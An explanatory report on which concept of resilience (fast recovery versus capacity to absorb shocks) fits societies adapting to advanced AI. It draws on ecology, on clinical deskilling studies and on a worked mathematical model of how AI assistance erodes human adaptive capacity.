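# Which concept of resilience suits societies adapting to advanced AI

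## What does resilience mean, and what is a regime shift?

Resilience is a system's ability to cope with disturbance. Engineers, ecologists and governments use the word for two different properties. One is the speed at which a system returns to its earlier state. The other is the amount of disturbance it can take before it settles into a different way of working. Ecologists began to separate the two in the 1970s. The difference affects how societies should adapt to artificial intelligence (AI), because a society could recover quickly from every small failure of its AI systems and still drift into a condition that it cannot easily leave.

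Suppose two hospitals use an AI system to diagnose patients. In the first, the system fails on a Monday. The doctors diagnose patients themselves, which takes longer, and a queue builds up. Technicians restore the system overnight, and by Thursday the queue is back to its usual length. In the second hospital, the system has run for ten years without a serious fault. The older doctors have retired, the younger ones trained with the system, and nobody on the staff can now diagnose a difficult case without it. If the system fails for a day, difficult cases go undiagnosed that day, and repairing it leaves the hospital as dependent as before.

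Both hospitals are invented, but clinicians do worry about ending up in the second. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, on what happens as dependence grows: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced software that flags suspicious growths. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these unaided procedures before the change and 22.4% after. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct test of the effect. Sánchez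 also cautions that the study covered only three months on either side of the change, so a different mix of patients could explain the drop, and that it cannot show a lasting loss. There is also evidence against deskilling in a study of similar software by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats as reassuring.

A system's state is the values, at a given moment, of the variables chosen to describe it. For a hospital, these variables might be the number of patients waiting and the share of difficult cases its doctors could diagnose unaided. The choice of variables matters, because an inspector who recorded only waiting times would find the two hospitals identical on any ordinary day. A disturbance is an event that pushes the system out of its current state, such as the Monday failure. An equilibrium is a state the system stays in unless something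 disturbs it.

Feedback occurs when a change in a system has effects that act back on that change. Stabilising feedback counteracts the change, as when a long queue leads managers to put on extra shifts, which shorten the queue. Reinforcing feedback amplifies it, as when doctors who lean on the AI get less practice, become less skilled, and then lean on it more.

### The ball and the landscape

Ecologists' standard picture of resilience and regime shifts is a ball on a hilly surface, which *Alternative stable states in ecology* (Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington, 2003) describes in detail. Each point on the surface represents a possible state of the system, and the ball's position represents its actual state. Left alone, the ball rolls downhill and comes to rest at the bottom of a valley, which is an equilibrium. The slopes represent the feedbacks that move the system there.

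If the surface has two valleys, the system can work in two lasting ways under the same outside conditions. A regime is a way of functioning that the system's own feedbacks keep in place. The valley around it is its basin of attraction, the set of states from which the system returns to that regime if left alone. A ridge separates the two basins. A regime shift is a lasting change from one regime to another. In the hospital, one valley is the regime in which doctors diagnose often enough to stay good at it, and the other is dependence.

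In real systems, the ball almost never lies still, because weather, chance and people's decisions keep moving it. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, therefore think of a system as moving around within a basin. A regime is a range of states, and ordinary ups and downs within that range are not signs of a regime shift.

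The ball can end up in the other valley in two ways. A shock can push the ball, which represents the system's state, over the ridge. Or a pressure can change the conditions that shape the landscape, so that the valley becomes shallow or narrow, or disappears. Beisner and colleagues illustrate both with a fishery in which deaths outnumber births once the stock falls below a certain size. One season of extreme overfishing can push the stock below that size, after which it keeps shrinking on its own. A gradual rise in the yearly catch instead raises the death rate, which changes the landscape until the stock can no longer settle at a large size. In practice the two often combine, and years of pressure shrink the valley until an ordinary shock is enough to push the ball out.

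For this reason, "threshold" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean the boundary that a shock must push the system across to leave a basin, or the level of outside pressure at which a regime disappears altogether. A hospital manager who asks "how long an outage could we survive?" is asking about a basin boundary, while one who asks "how much of our diagnosis can we hand over before unaided practice dies out?" is asking about a level of pressure.

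Whether something belongs to the ball or to the landscape depends partly on the time span. Beisner and colleagues point out that modellers treat a quantity as part of the state if it responds quickly to the rest of the system, and as a fixed condition if it responds slowly or not at all. A slow variable looks constant over days, but over years it changes and alters the landscape for the faster variables. For example, a hospital's queue changes by the hour, while the unaided skill of its doctors changes over years as they practise, forget, retire and train their successors. During any one outage that skill is effectively fixed, and it determines how long an outage the hospital can get through. Over a decade it can decline without anything seeming to go wrong on any single day.

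Shallow lakes show the whole sequence in nature. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how underwater plants keep such a lake clear. They take up nutrients, hold the sediment down and shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae, and the clear water in turn lets the plants grow. When fertiliser and sewage add nutrients, the water often stays clear for a long time, so someone who measured only its clarity would notice little. Past a critical nutrient level, the lake turns murky quite abruptly and the plants die off. Fish then maintain the new regime by eating the grazing animals and stirring up mud as they search for food.

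Cutting nutrients back to the level just before the collapse usually fails to bring the plants back. The water clears only at a substantially lower level, as happened with the vegetation of Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it means that removing the pressure that caused a shift does not by itself undo the shift. Between the two critical levels, the lake can be clear or murky, depending on its previous state. Experimenters have brought whole lakes back to a lasting clear state by removing most of the fish for a while, which pushes the ball back over the ridge, but this works only if the nutrient level is not too high. A hospital that depends on AI might face a similar problem, because switching the AI off would not restore the staff's lost skills. They would have to relearn those skills from teachers who still had them.

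Not every system behaves like this. Scheffer and colleagues note that deeper lakes may respond smoothly to nutrients, with no jump and no hysteresis. In their minimal model of a lake, two regimes are possible only if, over some range, nutrient recycling within the lake rises more steeply than nutrient removal. More generally, a reinforcing feedback must grow faster than the stabilising one over some range. A large change caused by AI is therefore not enough to show that a society has undergone a regime shift or could undergo one. To show either, researchers would have to identify the feedbacks and establish that they are strong enough.

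A regime shift can be fast or slow. In *Thresholds in Ecological and Social–Ecological Systems*, Walker and Meyers (2004) define it by the change in feedbacks, and they avoid the popular word "flip" because it suggests that everything visible changes at once. A lake can turn murky quickly, but a grassland turns into shrubland slowly, even though its course is set once the shrubs have thinned the grass so much that fires no longer spread and burn them back. Walker and Meyers think social systems can undergo regime shifts too. A slow shift would be harder to recognise, since people living through it would see only gradual change.

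### Two kinds of resilience

Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its equilibrium after a disturbance. It is usually measured by the return rate, the speed at which a small deviation from equilibrium shrinks. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different regime. The ecologist C. S. Holling drew the distinction in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) and named the two kinds in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). On the landscape, engineering resilience corresponds to the steepness of the valley's sides and ecological resilience to the valley's width.

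A valley can be steep and narrow or wide and shallow, so a system that recovers quickly can't necessarily absorb a large shock, and one that can absorb a large shock may recover slowly. The two properties interact when shocks come in quick succession. Suppose an outage adds 100 patients to a hospital's normal queue, and an identical outage follows two days later. If the staff clear half of the excess each day, 25 extra patients remain when the second outage begins, and the excess peaks at 125. If they clear only a tenth each day, 81 remain and the excess peaks at 181. Suppose also that beyond an excess of 150, exhausted staff start to resign, which lengthens the queue and causes more resignations. Only the slower hospital crosses that boundary, although the basin is equally wide for both.

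Neither property is good in itself. The dependent hospital may sit in a very deep valley, returning to dependence within months of every attempt at reform because staff have no time to relearn old skills. Walker and colleagues say that resilience is sometimes an obstacle to a change people want. People in a system may also disagree about which basin is desirable.

Walker and colleagues define adaptability as the capacity of the people in a system to influence its resilience. People can steer the system's state away from the edge of the basin, or they can change the landscape so that the edge moves. For example, a hospital steers when it calls in extra doctors during an outage, and it changes the landscape when it has its doctors reach their own diagnosis on every tenth case before they see the AI's answer.

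Transformability is the capacity to create a new regime when the existing one is untenable or unwanted. The paper's example is southeastern Zimbabwe, where decades of cattle ranching had left the land worse for livestock and the terms of trade had declined. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, landholders removed the cattle and fences and combined many ranches into a few wildlife reserves, which they ran jointly for tourism and hunting. Restoring the old regime would have been the wrong goal. Medicine may offer a milder case. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon whom Tanner quotes, once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would be helpless when a complication forced them to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications themselves. If he is right, part of the lost skill no longer matters, and the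 profession has moved to a different regime that works.

### Advanced AI and adaptation to it

This report uses "advanced AI" as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) do in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, to mean systems that approach and exceed human capabilities. Such systems already exist for some medical tasks. Tanner reports a Harvard-led study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model long since overtaken by newer ones, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency-room triage and at managing cases. More specialised AI is used in routine care. Sánchez describes a trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a much simpler program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction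 to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently.

Adaptation to AI means changes in society that reduce the harm expected from a given spread of a given AI capability. The definition, which follows Bernardi and colleagues, holds the technology fixed. A developer who withholds a diagnostic model has not adapted to it in this sense, whereas a hospital that installs the model and keeps its doctors in practice has. (The same paper uses "resilience" for the capacity to adapt, which is different again from both of Holling's concepts.)

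Three questions follow for a society adapting to AI. Should it aim mainly to return quickly to normal after each failure or misuse of AI, or to widen the basin of the regime it wants to keep? Is it enough to keep society recoverable, meaning that feasible action can still bring it back to acceptable conditions, which need not be the original ones? And could anyone detect an AI-driven regime shift early enough to act? The sepsis program gives some reason to doubt it. When researchers checked its predictions against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Hospitals had been using it routinely without recognising this, which Sánchez attributes to clinicians seeing its alerts one patient at a time.

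## Why did ecologists separate fast recovery from the capacity to absorb shocks?

Holling separated fast recovery from the capacity to absorb shocks in 1973 because he suspected that managers who held a fishery or a forest steady might be making it easier to destroy. In Lake Michigan, one of his cases, boats landed around six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose noticeably for four years, but by the 1950s the trout had almost vanished. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built, although lampreys were still very scarce when the trout collapsed. Holling argued that years of fishing had reduced the stock's capacity to absorb losses without any obvious sign of trouble, so a small extra loss was enough to cause the collapse. He thought a change in climate or a new competitor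 would have had the same effect without the lamprey.

The standard mathematics of the time was little help with such a case. Ecologists would find the equilibrium of a model, such as one of predators and prey, and test whether a tiny deviation from it would grow or shrink. They used tiny deviations because, close to an equilibrium, they could replace difficult equations with simple linear ones. The classic models tended to be stable from every starting point or from none. Holling and a colleague had built a more realistic simulation, in which predators attacked some prey more than others and prey failed to reproduce once they became too scarce. Its populations settled down from some starting points and died out from others. The starting points from which they settled down formed a basin around the equilibrium, and testing tiny deviations could not locate the basin's edge.

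Holling therefore gave the two properties separate names. In 1973 he called engineering resilience "stability", and counted a system as more stable the faster it returned to equilibrium and the less it fluctuated. He used "resilience" for what is now called ecological resilience. He introduced the present names in 1996. Thorén and Olsson (2017) point out in *Is resilience a normative concept?* that the underlying concepts did not change. But a reader who goes from one Holling paper to the other can easily take "stability" to mean the wrong concept.

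The spruce-fir forests of eastern Canada absorb shocks well even though they don't settle quickly into a steady state. The spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats conifer needles, is very rare there for decades at a time because birds and other enemies keep it down. When a run of dry years coincides with large stands of mature balsam fir, it multiplies faster than its enemies can eat it. The outbreak kills most of the mature fir, then the budworm runs out of food and collapses. Spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out, can then grow alongside young fir. Holling counted six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. The forest has very low engineering resilience because its populations swing wildly, but the swings renew it, and he credited them with its great ecological resilience.

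### How steady management can shrink a basin

Holling's central claim was that people can shrink the whole system's basin by holding one variable steady. His 1996 chapter applies this claim to three managed ecosystems.

Wild herds on the dry grasslands of eastern and southern Africa used to graze hard for a while and then move on. Two groups of grasses grew together. One had deep roots and could survive drought and heavy grazing. The other put its growth into leaves, which made it more productive but vulnerable to drought, and grazing animals preferred it. The leafy grasses spread between the herds' visits, and each bout of intense grazing gave the deep-rooted grasses the advantage again. Ranchers replaced this pattern with cattle at a moderate, constant density. Without the bouts of intense grazing, the deep-rooted grasses dwindled, and the soil lost its capacity to hold water as a result.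 The land produced more in the short term, but a drought that the old mixture would have survived could now turn it into woody shrubland.

The authorities in New Brunswick began spraying insecticide against the budworm in the 1950s. Defoliation fell, trees lived longer, and the pulp industry built more mills. But the spraying left a moderate infestation across ever larger areas of similar, partly protected forest, which could feed a worse outbreak than any before. It became dangerous to stop spraying, even as rising oil prices and public worry about the pesticides made it more expensive to continue. In the late 1970s an inventory showed that the existing mills would not have enough wood.

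On the west coast of North America, salmon hatcheries made catches larger and more predictable, so commercial and sport fishermen invested and fished more. Boats caught wild and hatchery fish alike, and the extra fishing wiped out many of the less productive wild stocks. The industry came to depend on a few hatchery stocks, whose productivity then began to fall as ocean conditions changed.

Steadiness did harm in a different way in each case. On the grassland, it removed the occasional stress that had maintained a reserve of hardy, deep-rooted plants. In the forest, it let the fuel for a disaster build up. With the salmon, it led people to depend more heavily on the catch. A hospital that relies on a diagnostic AI could repeat the grassland and salmon cases. If the AI never failed, staff could lose their skill at diagnosing without it, as the grassland lost its hardy plants, and the hospital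 would have good reason to cut the staff who could still manage without it.

Holling saw a parallel decline in the institutions. As they pursued efficiency, the agencies became more short-sighted, the industries more dependent, and the public less trusting. He first thought this process was one-way, but by the 1980s he believed a crisis could break it. His best example was New Brunswick, where, after the inventory, a new law restructured forest licensing and gave local companies more room to innovate within regional goals.

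### The case of warm-blooded animals

Holling tested his argument against birds and mammals, which should not exist if holding a variable steady always ended this way. They keep their body temperature within a narrow range, close to the level that would kill them, and use about ten times as much energy on metabolism as cold-blooded animals do.

Holling collected figures from the physiological literature on the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive. The range is about 40 °C for cold-blooded land animals, whose body temperature follows that of the air. It is about 30 °C for cold-blooded water animals, which the water shields from extremes, and about 20 °C for warm-blooded animals. The less an animal's internal temperature varies, the less variation it can survive. Holling concluded that reducing variability "inevitably" reduces resilience in the part of the system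 being regulated.

Three approximate figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. The groups differ in many ways besides how much their temperature varies, and the comparison cannot show whether regulation or narrow tolerance came first, since animals with a narrow tolerance would also have had more need to regulate. His 1973 paper cites broader evidence, an analysis of thirty years of records on Canada's major forest insects. Populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely but could withstand extreme years, while those in mild climates were more constant and coped worse with a rare extreme. This is also a correlation, but it supports the same conclusion.

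Even if the loss is real, it affects only one variable. A reindeer dies if its blood warms by several degrees, but it survives winters that would kill any lizard. Its basin is narrower than a lizard's in body temperature but much wider in weather. Holling made essentially this point when he wrote that warm-blooded animals move variability from inside the body to the outside world, where it opens up habitats that cold-blooded animals cannot use.

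Holling attributed their success to the kind of regulation. Five mechanisms control a mammal's temperature, from evaporative cooling to metabolic heat. None is especially efficient, but they work over somewhat different, overlapping ranges of conditions, and all of them keep responding to the body's actual temperature. The budworm's natural enemies regulate its numbers in a similar way. About 35 bird species eat its larvae, some steadily at almost any density and others heavily within a narrow range of densities, so together they limit the budworm even when one species has a bad year. Ecologists call this functional diversity, meaning that several species do the same job but respond differently to changing conditions. Holling compared it to an investor's portfolio. In his failed cases, the managers had relied on one rigid method and had gradually paid less attention to what they were regulating.

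So less variability does not always reduce a system's resilience. The danger is greatest when a single method regulates the system and the alternatives decay from disuse. For a hospital, this would favour having a second, differently built system and doctors who still form their own opinions alongside an AI, even though the overlap looks wasteful on most days. The animals prove only that tight regulation and persistence can go together. Evolution discarded the arrangements that failed over a very long time, and no one can count them.

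Variety across space can also help. In one experiment that Holling cites, the populations of a predatory mite and the mite it ate oscillated more and more widely when both could move freely around a small enclosure. When barriers slowed their movement, the two species persisted together. In 1973 Holling advised keeping options open, preserving heterogeneity and planning for events that nobody has predicted.

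### How strong is the evidence for alternative stable states?

Ecological resilience, as Holling defined it in 1996, is a useful measure only if a system has more than one possible regime, or what ecologists call "alternative stable states". He said that anyone who assumes a single stable state can measure only behaviour near equilibrium, such as return time. The usefulness of his definition in ecology therefore depends on whether real ecosystems have alternative stable states.

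The evidence in Holling's 1973 paper was suggestive. Several fish stocks in the Great Lakes stayed low after fishing eased, as did the perch in part of Lake Windermere in England after an experimental fishery trapped most of them. But Holling admitted that his sample was biased and that some badly disturbed systems recovered fully, mostly open ones that plants or animals from elsewhere could recolonise. A single hospital is open in this sense because it can hire doctors who kept their skills elsewhere, as long as such doctors remain. In *Resilience Redounding*, an introduction to a reprint of the paper, Savage thinks that Holling drew few true conclusions and that the paper is better read as a call to arms.

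A sudden change observed in the field may not mean that an ecosystem has alternative stable states. The system may be responding steeply to a pressure and go back just as steeply when the pressure eases, or it may be passing through a long natural cycle. In *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005) give the example of the North Pacific, whose often-cited "regime shifts" look like part of a regular cycle in longer records. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) likewise concluded that field observations provide only hints of such states and that ecologists also need experiments and models.

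Schröder and colleagues accept four kinds of experiment as conclusive:

- Raise an outside pressure until the system shifts, then lower it again and look for hysteresis.
- Disturb the system briefly and then leave it alone. It fails to recover if the disturbance has pushed it into another basin.
- Start several copies of the system in different states under identical conditions, and see whether they stay different.
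- Treat several copies identically, and see whether chance alone sends them to different lasting states.

They add a demanding condition, that a state counts as stable only if it lasts until every individual present at the start has been replaced. Otherwise the experimenters may only be watching long-lived survivors of the old state die off. This condition is a reason for caution about one of Holling's own examples. In a 17-year grazing experiment in the American West, removing the cattle did not bring grass back once trees and shrubs had taken over, but mesquite, one of the invading trees, can live much longer than 17 years.

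Of the 35 experiments the three authors found, 14 did not qualify, mostly because they were too short. Thirteen of the remaining 21 demonstrated alternative stable states, and eight showed that there were none. Ten of the twelve conclusive laboratory experiments were positive, compared with three of the nine in the field, and none of the positive results came from the sea. Yet *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, still lists coral reefs among the classic examples, along with shallow lakes, rangelands and forests.

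Reef models show that a sudden collapse is weak evidence that the damage will be hard to undo. *Macroalgae size refuge from herbivory promotes alternative stable states on coral reefs* compares two models, each run with thousands of random combinations of parameters. In the simpler model, the reef went from coral to algae over a narrow range of grazing in roughly 70% of the combinations, but only about 6% showed hysteresis, which makes such a change hard to reverse. The other model separates the algae into growth stages, and about 75% of its combinations showed hysteresis. Adding that one biological detail made hysteresis far more common, but an observer who saw only the sudden loss of coral could not have told whether hysteresis was present.

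Later studies have found evidence on both sides. In *Alternative stable states in the intestinal ecosystem*, researchers gave 58 rats different doses of a gut-irritating chemical in their drinking water, then returned them all to the same conditions. Some 38 or 45 days later, the rats fell into two distinct groups by both gut bacteria and inflammation. This is good evidence of a shift that outlasts its cause, at least for the bacteria, which had gone through many generations while the rats had not. *The absence of alternative stable states in vegetation cover of northeastern India* reports the opposite result for a whole region.

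Some ecosystems have alternative stable states, but many don't, and researchers have to establish them case by case. The standard is harder to meet for societies, because nobody can run twenty copies of a country from different starting points. And if the rule about replacement applies to people, a new social regime would have to outlast the careers of everyone who was there when it began.

### Does the idea carry over to societies?

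*Why resilience is unappealing to social science* (Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues at Lund University, 2015) explains why many social scientists doubt the concept of resilience. The disputed points include where a system's boundaries lie, whether it has equilibria and thresholds, and what its function is supposed to be.

Unlike a lake, a society includes people who look ahead. Modellers had predicted New Brunswick's wood shortage before the inventory confirmed it, and the province rewrote its rules while it still had a forest. *Double coupling* (2015) makes a related criticism, that researchers usually connect society to nature only through material effects and so leave out the meanings and experiences that guide what people do. Foresight does not always help, as the salmon fishermen discovered after investing because catches had been steady. But because people act on what they expect, a basin's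 edge can move once they believe they know where it is, which makes it harder to measure than in a lake.

A second difficulty is deciding where a system's boundaries lie. Holling inherited from his field the assumption that nature consists of systems. Limn's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* traces this assumption to cybernetics, the postwar study of self-regulating machines and organisms, and finds that by the late 1960s systems ecologists no longer thought it needed arguing. The shore is a reasonable boundary for a lake, but a society has no obvious boundary, and people disagree about what has to survive for it to count as the same society.

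Thorén and Olsson define resilience as a system's ability to absorb a disturbance while keeping some chosen property. Their best example is a community that moves away after a series of severe storms. The same events count as adaptation, and so as resilience, if the community is essentially its people and their ties, but as collapse if it is essentially a place. Thorén and Olsson conclude that the definition is descriptive, but that choosing the property usually involves value judgments when the system is social. Likewise, the hospital in which nobody can diagnose without AI may be highly resilient if the chosen property is producing correct diagnoses, but not at all resilient if it is having staff who know how to make them.

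Whoever chooses the property also has some power over the outcome, and critics think systems language can hide this. An official can call a workforce resilient because it absorbed a wave of layoffs, without mentioning who ordered them or who gained. Thorén and Olsson also report the broader criticism that talk of resilience suits free-market styles of government and, because it sounds neutral, leaves little room for political alternatives.

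Resilience researchers have long accepted that bad regimes can be resilient too, and they deny that their field ignores conflict. Two of them, Hahn and Nykvist, reviewed 183 papers to check. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Who's got the power?* (2017) presents their review as a refutation of the critics, because a third of the papers treated adaptation as something people do deliberately. But the abstract of Hahn and Nykvist's *Are adaptations self-organized, autonomous, and harmonious?* (2017) also reports that 51% treated it as something the system does by itself. In a larger set of 798 papers, only 44 mentioned "power" in the title, abstract or keywords. That search misses discussion in the body of a paper, but on these numbers the critics had a fair complaint about much of the field. Hahn and Nykvist recommend that authors who call an outcome desirable say by whose standard.

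The field has since moved towards its critics. *Expanding the contribution of the social sciences to social-ecological resilience research* (Stone-Jovicich, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) introduced a collection of social science work on resilience. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Pushing the frontiers of social-ecological resilience* (2021) describes a research agenda that includes institutions, beliefs and values. Some critics find this even more worrying. *Resilience as the policing of critique* contends that the discourse absorbs each objection and turns it into another tool of government, so the more seriously one engages with it, the harder it becomes to oppose.

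That last objection would count against almost any theory that has been revised in response to criticism, and it gives no reason to think that societies lack basins or feedbacks. The point about values is harder to answer, because measuring a basin can't settle which regime is worth keeping. Olsson and colleagues would prefer researchers to use the core concepts of social science in their own right instead of folding everything into one theory of resilience. For AI, researchers would then use ecologists' models to describe how dependence reinforces itself, and political and economic analysis to find out who profits from the dependence and who can refuse it.

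## How do the two kinds of resilience differ in a model of reliance on AI?

A small mathematical model can be used to calculate both kinds of resilience for the same system and see where they differ. In *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, Battu (2026) describes how a group of people can lose the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems when AI takes over the work they learn it from. Battu calls this ability adaptive capacity. In a hospital, it would include diagnosing a disease that none of the doctors has seen before, or working out why the AI has started giving odd answers.

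A lack of adaptive capacity may show only when the usual way of working is no longer the best. In Battu's model, the chance of moving to a better way falls exponentially as adaptive capacity shrinks, and it falls more steeply if the better way is very different from the current one.

### What the equation contains

Capacity, written z, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). It changes over time according to

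dz/dt = ηsz²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The left side is how fast capacity rises or falls. On the right, the first term is the capacity people gain by exploring, and the second is the capacity they lose by not exploring.

Exploration, s, is the extent to which people search for solutions themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1. Battu suggests measuring it by, for example, the number of competing hypotheses a team considers or the amount of trial code it discards. The productivity of exploration, η (eta), would rise with better mentoring. The factor (1 − z) slows the gain as capacity nears its maximum. Unused capacity decays at a rate ρ (rho). If people stopped exploring altogether, capacity would shrink to about 37% of its starting level after a time of 1/ρ. Battu sets η = 4 and ρ = 1, so 1/ρ is the unit of time.

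AI enters Battu's model by displacing human exploration, which is set at s = 0.85 − 0.6a, where a is the intensity of AI assistance from 0 to 1. Exploration therefore falls from 0.85 without AI to 0.25 under full assistance.

The square on z represents increasing returns, meaning that the same exploration builds more capacity in people who already have more. A doctor who knows a disease well learns more from an unusual case of it than one who has barely heard of it. When capacity is low, halving it cuts the gain to roughly a quarter but the loss only to a half. Below a certain level, which is a basin boundary, the gain is therefore smaller than the loss, and capacity shrinks to zero.

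### Calculating the two measures

At an equilibrium, gain equals loss. This is always true at z = 0. To find any other equilibrium, divide both terms by ηsz, which leaves

z(1 − z) = q, where q = ρ(1 − s)/(ηs)

The left side is largest at z = ½, where it equals ¼. If q is below ¼, the equation has two solutions:

z_H = ½(1 + √(1 − 4q)) and z_L = ½(1 − √(1 − 4q))

Capacity rises to z_H when it is between z_L and z_H, because people gain it faster than they lose it. It falls back to z_H when it is above z_H, and falls to zero when it is below z_L. The high state z_H is the equilibrium of a regime in which people explore enough to stay capable, and z_L is the boundary of its basin of attraction.

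If q is above ¼, loss exceeds gain at every positive level of capacity and the high regime no longer exists. With Battu's values, this happens when exploration drops below 0.5, which means AI assistance above about 0.583. The model therefore has a threshold in both senses, with z_L as the basin boundary and about 0.583 as the critical level of pressure.

Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of dynamical systems*, give precise definitions of more than twenty measures of resilience. Their "distance to threshold" is the shortest distance from an equilibrium to the edge of its basin, which is a measure of ecological resilience. In Battu's model it is

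z_H − z_L = √(1 − 4q)

For engineering resilience they use the time in which a small deviation shrinks to 37% of its size. The return rate is one divided by that time. To find it, rewrite Battu's equation in terms of its two solutions:

dz/dt = ηsz(z_H − z)(z − z_L)

If capacity is a tiny amount x below z_H, the middle bracket equals x and z can be replaced by z_H everywhere else. Capacity then recovers at a speed of ηs·z_H·(z_H − z_L) times x, so the return rate is

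ηs·z_H·(z_H − z_L)

The formulas give these values:

| AI assistance a | Exploration s | High state z_H | Basin boundary z_L | Distance z_H − z_L | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.954 | 0.046 | 0.91 | 2.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.856 | 0.144 | 0.71 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.713 | 0.287 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 0.58 | 0.502 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Both measures approach zero as assistance approaches 0.583, and they fall faster near that point. Raising assistance from 0 to 0.3 shortens the distance by about 0.20, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.58 shortens it by about 0.34. At a = 0.58, capacity is still more than half its level without AI, but a loss of only 0.09 would start a collapse.

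The return rate falls because one of its factors is the distance. Without AI, a small deviation shrinks to 37% of its initial size in about a third of a time unit. At a = 0.58 this takes about ten time units, an effect called critical slowing down. As long as η and ρ stay the same, measuring the return rate, either directly or indirectly through variance and autocorrelation, therefore also gives some information about the width of the basin. But η and ρ may differ between two societies, or change within one as AI spreads, and then the return rate and the basin width can move in opposite directions.

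### A faster recovery that ends in collapse

Suppose a group suddenly loses 0.5 of its capacity, perhaps because an employer lays off many of its most experienced people. Without AI, capacity drops from 0.954 to 0.454, which is far above the basin boundary of 0.046, and it recovers to 0.9 within about 1.4 time units. At a = 0.5, the same loss reduces capacity from 0.713 to 0.213, which is below the boundary of 0.287. Capacity then keeps shrinking and reaches 0.1 after about 4.8 time units.

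Multiplying both η and ρ by 5 makes people in the second group build and lose capacity five times as fast. The return rate at a = 0.5 rises from 0.67 to 3.35, so the group now recovers from small setbacks more quickly than the group without AI. But q depends only on the ratio of ρ to η, which has not changed, so z_H and z_L stay the same. The loss of 0.5 still ends in collapse, and capacity now falls to 0.1 in about one time unit.

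Conversely, dividing η and ρ by 5 in the group without AI lowers its return rate to 0.59, so it returns more slowly than the original group at a = 0.5. The group still survives the loss because its basin is as wide as before.

Doubling η while leaving ρ unchanged, for instance by teaching people better, also speeds up recovery at a = 0.5. The return rate becomes 2.99, a little below the 3.35 of the group in which everything happens faster. But the basin widens from 0.43 to 0.77, so the group easily survives the loss of 0.5. Measuring only how quickly the groups recover from small setbacks would rank them about equally, with the faster group slightly ahead, even though that group collapses after the loss of 0.5.

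Krakovská and colleagues found a similar conflict in a standard model of animal populations, which has the same mathematical form as Battu's. In this model, a population below a critical size dies out. They compared five imaginary species with different growth rates and critical sizes. In their formulas, the species that recovers fastest, at a rate of 4.3, can lose only 30% of its population without dying out, while the slowest, at 2.0, can lose 80%. They conclude that which species is more resilient depends on the kind of disturbance. For one large shock, they recommend measuring resilience by the distance to the threshold, because a high growth rate doesn't help a population that has already fallen below its critical size.

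### How long the change stays reversible

The shock test assumes a fixed level of assistance. If a group without AI instead adopts full assistance overnight, the high regime disappears at once, but capacity takes time to fall from 0.954. Giving up AI restores the high regime, and capacity then recovers if it is still above 0.046, the basin boundary without AI. From the equation, capacity takes about 5.1 time units to fall that far. If the group gives up AI after that, capacity keeps falling because the group is outside the high regime's basin.

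The 5.1 units are the time the group has to reverse course. It has much longer if assistance exceeds the critical level of 0.583 by less, with about 11.5 units at a = 0.7 and about 32 at a = 0.6. It has less time if it can't give up AI completely, because it must then stay above a higher basin boundary. Under full assistance, a group has about 3.4 units if it can cut back only to 0.3, and about 2.2 if it can cut back only to 0.5. A society that has built its other institutions around AI may be unable to give it up completely.

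A system can therefore exceed the critical level of pressure without undergoing a regime shift. In *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017) calculated how long a system can stay above such a level when the pressure rises and falls slowly. One of their examples is a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which the rains fail if the land and air keep reflecting more than about 53% of incoming sunlight. When they temporarily raised the reflected share to a peak 1 or 2 percentage points above that level, the monsoon weakened and then recovered. When the peak was 3 points above it and held for only slightly longer, the monsoon shut down. For a system to recover from an overshoot near the critical level, the size of the overshoot multiplied by the square of its duration must stay below a fixed limit, so an overshoot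 four times as large can last only half as long.

Larger overshoots leave less time than this rule implies. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, derived an exact limit for a pressure that someone switches on and off abruptly, using the simplest equation in which a regime disappears at a critical level:

T = (2/√H) · arctan(1/√H)

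Here H is the size of the overshoot divided by the margin by which the pressure normally stays below the critical level, and T is the longest safe duration, measured on the system's own timescale. For small overshoots, quadrupling H halves T, as in the slow case, but for large ones doubling H is enough. Battu's equation is more complicated but shows the same tendency. Full assistance exceeds 0.583 by 25 times as much as a = 0.6 does. The square rule alone would make the longest safe duration five times shorter, but it is about six times shorter.

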